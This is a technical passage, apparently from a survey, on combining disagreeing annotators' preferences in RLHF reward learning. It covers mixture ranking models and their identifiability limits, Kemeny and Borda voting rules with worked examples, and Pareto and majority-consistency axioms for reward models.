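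Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead give more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far. If two groups have past alignment scores of 0.8 and 0.6, their formula gives them weights of 0.12 and 0.88. In tests on survey questions with countries as the groups, it made the rewards more equal while keeping alignment scores competitive. However, a group whose answers were mostly noise would also look badly served, and this rule would keep raising its weight.

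### Fitting several rankings at once

Instead of choosing between the six and the four, one can learn a separate ranking for each group. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, assume that the rankings come from $k$ groups, each with its own Plackett-Luce model. If group $c$ supplies a share $\alpha_c$ of the rankings, the probability of a ranking $\sigma$ is

$$P(\sigma \mid x) = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \alpha_c\, P_c(\sigma \mid x)$$

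The method receives no labels showing which group each ranking came from. It estimates how likely each ranking is under each group's model, retrains every model with the rankings weighted by those probabilities, and repeats. Ideally, it would find one group with a share of 0.6 that prefers brief answers and another with a share of 0.4 that prefers detailed ones.

Short rankings may not contain enough information to identify groups of annotators with different preferences. Suppose half of the annotators rank four responses A-B-C-D and the other half B-A-D-C, but each person ranks only three of the four. We can tell from the data that half prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, but not whether those are the same people. Two groups with the orders A-B-D-C and B-A-C-D would produce the same three-way rankings.

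If each group of annotators has its own Plackett-Luce model, the mixture of these models is generally unidentifiable when the number of groups exceeds half the number of responses in each ranking. At least two different mixtures then fit the data equally well. Two groups require rankings of at least four responses, and three require at least six. Pairs, the usual form of preference data, aren't enough even for two groups. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, a method that used pairs did no better than guessing when there were three or four groups.

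To fix this, they generate extra responses with the starting model and place them, unordered, below the ones that annotators ranked. They prove that the longer lists make the groups identifiable if the rankings follow the ranking model. But here the extra responses are always placed at the bottom, and no annotator has compared them with anything. The ranking model can fit that part of the data by giving them all very low scores, and then they have almost no effect on how it divides the annotators. Tripling the list length did improve performance by 4.6% in the experiments, so the extra responses may help training in some other way.

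On two datasets, MoPLEx improved grouping accuracy by 43.7% and ranking accuracy by 15.2% on average, compared with a single Plackett-Luce model or a mixture based on pairs. The groups were more clearly defined than they would be in ordinary data, because they were GPT-4's separate rating criteria in UltraFeedback and simulated people in PERSONA.

The limit on ranking length applies when each ranking stands alone. If the data record who made each ranking, a few dozen pairs from one person are enough to show that the person likes detail. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes models that predict each annotator's labels separately and that matched or beat the baselines on seven subjective tasks. Weak sources are even easier to track than people, because a developer always knows which rule or judge produced a ranking. It would therefore make sense to group sources by their behavior across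 prompts before looking for groups in individual rankings.

A developer who can't identify the groups can still keep a record of the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that output a range of possible scores for each response. Their dataset, HH-RLHF, combines labels from annotators who judged helpfulness with labels from others who judged harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful response for 25% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Scoring each response by the low end of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method to detect contested pairs. Given one contested and one uncontested pair from MultiPref, their method would identify the contested one 62% of the time, compared with 46% for a standard reward model.

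Even if the groups are correct, it is still unclear which group's model should answer a new user. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that a method that models diverse preferences can still reduce them to one target. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) suggest showing the user several responses. They prove that with $k$ responses, a suitably trained model can satisfy users at least as well as any rival's single response with probability $k/(k+1)$, which is two-thirds for two responses and 90% for nine. They also prove that no method can guarantee a higher probability.

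Ordinary RLHF gains little from extra responses because it tends to settle on the majority's favorite. A pair with one brief and one detailed answer would please all ten annotators, but a model that writes brief answers 98% of the time would produce such a pair only about 3% of the time.

### Choosing a voting rule

If a developer needs a single ranking, combining annotators' preferences becomes a voting problem. The Kemeny rule is statistically justified when the rankings are noisy versions of one true ranking, but when annotators want different things, that justification doesn't apply and the rule is one of many a developer could choose.

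Combining their rankings may not produce a single best order. If three equal groups of annotators rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, these orders tie, each with a total distance of 4 from the groups' rankings. Whichever one the developer picks, two-thirds of the annotators prefer a particular other response to the one in first place. For example, if A is first, two-thirds prefer C to A.

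Language-model judges can produce the same kind of loop by contradicting themselves, but here every person is consistent. More or better annotators wouldn't remove the loop. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) relates such problems to a theorem the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. With three or more options, no rule can always produce a ranking that respects unanimous preferences, orders each pair based only on how people ranked that pair, and doesn't simply follow one person.

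Voting rules can also disagree when the majority preferences don't form a loop. Let A be a brief answer, B a brief answer with an example, and C a long tutorial. Six annotators rank them A-B-C, and the other four, who dislike very short answers, rank them B-C-A. The Kemeny rule returns A-B-C, which contradicts 8 of the 30 pairwise votes. The Borda count, which gives each response points for its position in each ranking, returns B-A-C, which contradicts 10.

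The Borda count instead ranks each response by its average share of the vote against the others. A gets 60% against both B and C, so it averages 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, which averages 70%. C averages 20%. The Borda order is therefore B-A-C, which puts first a compromise that nobody ranks last, while the Kemeny rule returns the exact ranking the six annotators gave.

Standard reward learning implicitly ranks responses by their Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for a reward model trained on pooled comparisons, provided that there is unlimited data, every pair is equally likely to be compared, and the model can give each response any score. In the example, the Bradley-Terry formula gives B a score of about 1.55, A 1.24 and C 0. The model predicts that people will choose B over A 58% of the time, although 60% chose A.

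A developer who chooses when to combine rankings is therefore also choosing a voting rule. The reward model learns to score A highest if the developer merges the ten rankings with the Kemeny rule and trains on the result, but it learns to score B highest if the developer trains on all ten separately.

One weakness of the Borda count is that adding a response can reverse the order of two others. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would beat B by six votes to four. The Borda count also rewards strategic voting. If three of the six who prefer A to B falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 55% and A would win. Contractors paid by the hour have little reason to do this, but users who want to influence a chatbot might. Strategic voting isn't a concern with rules and judges, but a developer could still change the Borda order by accident by adding several poor responses to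 a prompt.

### When training overrules a unanimous vote

A reward model won't necessarily follow a combined ranking, even a sound one. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices on all pairs form a ranking that the reward model can represent, the model returns that ranking.

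They prove that when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features of the responses, training with the Bradley-Terry loss, or nearly any other convex loss, can violate both requirements. The basic difficulty is that such a reward can't rank responses in every possible order. For instance, if three responses have values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, no weighted sum can put the middle one first.

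Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how a learned reward can contradict even a unanimous preference. Disagreement keeps the reward's weights from growing without limit, because a large gap in score produces a high loss whenever some annotators prefer the lower-scoring response. With the total weight effectively fixed, training puts most of it on features that differ greatly or often between responses. If two responses are nearly identical, and everyone prefers one for a small advantage on a feature with little weight, the reward can rank them in the wrong order. With an explicit limit on the weights, this can happen even with one annotator, so training on a single combined ranking doesn't rule it out.

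The Kemeny rule never reverses a unanimous preference when it can choose among all possible orders. Ge and colleagues show that it too can reverse one when it must choose among the orders that a weighted sum can produce. They propose a rule that satisfies both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that could go there without breaking a unanimous preference and chooses the one that wins the most majority contests.

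These results show what can happen, and real reward models are neural networks that learn their own features. But more flexible rewards don't entirely remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both requirements can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail with small neural networks. They also show that weighted sums satisfy Pareto optimality under idealized conditions, where the compared responses always differ by the same amount and in all directions equally often, though majority consistency can still fail.

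Hundreds of annotators rarely all agree, so the first requirement has limited practical importance for human data. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. A panel of five or six weak sources is similar to a set of principles, since all the sources will often agree on a pair of responses.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how far a weighted sum is from meeting the requirements by finding the smallest total correction to the responses' scores that would satisfy them. The corrections can't carry over to new responses, so a second version of the method also penalizes the weighted sum for each comparison it gets wrong without them. On real preferences from several annotators, this version reduced violations by 16% compared with ordinary Bradley-Terry training.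 A developer can look for the most serious violations more simply, by running the trained reward model on the pairs where every source agreed and counting how many it reverses.
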